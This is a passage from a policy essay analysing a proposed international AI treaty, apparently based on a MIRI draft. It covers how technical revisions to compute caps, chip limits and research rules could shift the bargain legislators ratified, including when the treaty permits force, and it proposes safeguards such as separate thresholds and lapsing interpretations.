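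Only the layered treaty would put a real domestic obstacle in the way of an American leader who wanted to withdraw, and only if a court upheld a law like Section 1250A, which no court has yet considered. A Chinese leader would also need the Standing Committee's approval to leave the treaty with ratified amendments, though the committee follows the party leadership. Under all four designs, an American or Chinese leader could instead stay in and block every reduction while the cap loosened threefold each year. The layered treaty could prevent this if its cap fell by formula unless the council voted otherwise.

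### When a revision changes the bargain

Suppose a senator votes for the MIRI draft because it regulates data centres. The draft limits unmonitored chips to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and which MIRI compares to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, keeping the limit as strict would require the technical body to cut it to fewer than two chips after two years and about 0.6 of a chip after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so the limit after three years would equal two to six home computers. The technical body would have followed the approved method at each step, but the rule the senator supported for data centres would now apply to households. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable, and they would restrict research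 partly to avoid it.

The research rules can change even more. The technical body may redefine restricted research, and parties must stop people from publishing, teaching or funding whatever it prohibits. The body also keeps a list of permitted techniques for training above 10²² FLOP. Removing one technique could halt every supervised run that uses it.

Lowering the cap can widen the circumstances in which the agreement permits force. Under Article II, the parties presume that unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. Article XII allows military action against such projects if it is necessary and proportionate, normally after other measures have failed. If the Director-General lowered the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³, an unauthorised run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would fall under that presumption from the same day. A legislature that delegates this technical figure therefore also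 delegates part of the decision about when a state may attack another's data centre.

Drafters could use two numbers to separate these effects. The council could quickly lower the number that triggers inspection or a pause, while the number that creates the presumption about superintelligence stayed where the legislatures set it. The ratified text could also forbid some revisions, such as extending the chip limit to equipment that households commonly own. This would leave a gap in enforcement if home computers became powerful enough to train dangerous models, but legislators would then have to decide openly whether to close it.

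Someone must also judge whether a revision is fundamental enough to need ratification by the legislatures. The limits on the council will be weak if it judges its own powers, and every party will have a veto if any party can stop a revision by calling it fundamental. An independent panel of lawyers could decide while the revision applied provisionally. A revision that the panel considered fundamental would lapse after six months unless the legislatures ratified it.

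A numerical range cannot limit how officials interpret a definition. The MIRI draft restricts research that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and officials could read "significantly" more broadly or narrowly without changing the text. Legislatures could let each new interpretation stand for a year and then lapse unless they approved it. The usual wait in Senate committee is a year or two, so many interpretations would lapse before a vote unless the Senate first agreed to a deadline for considering them.
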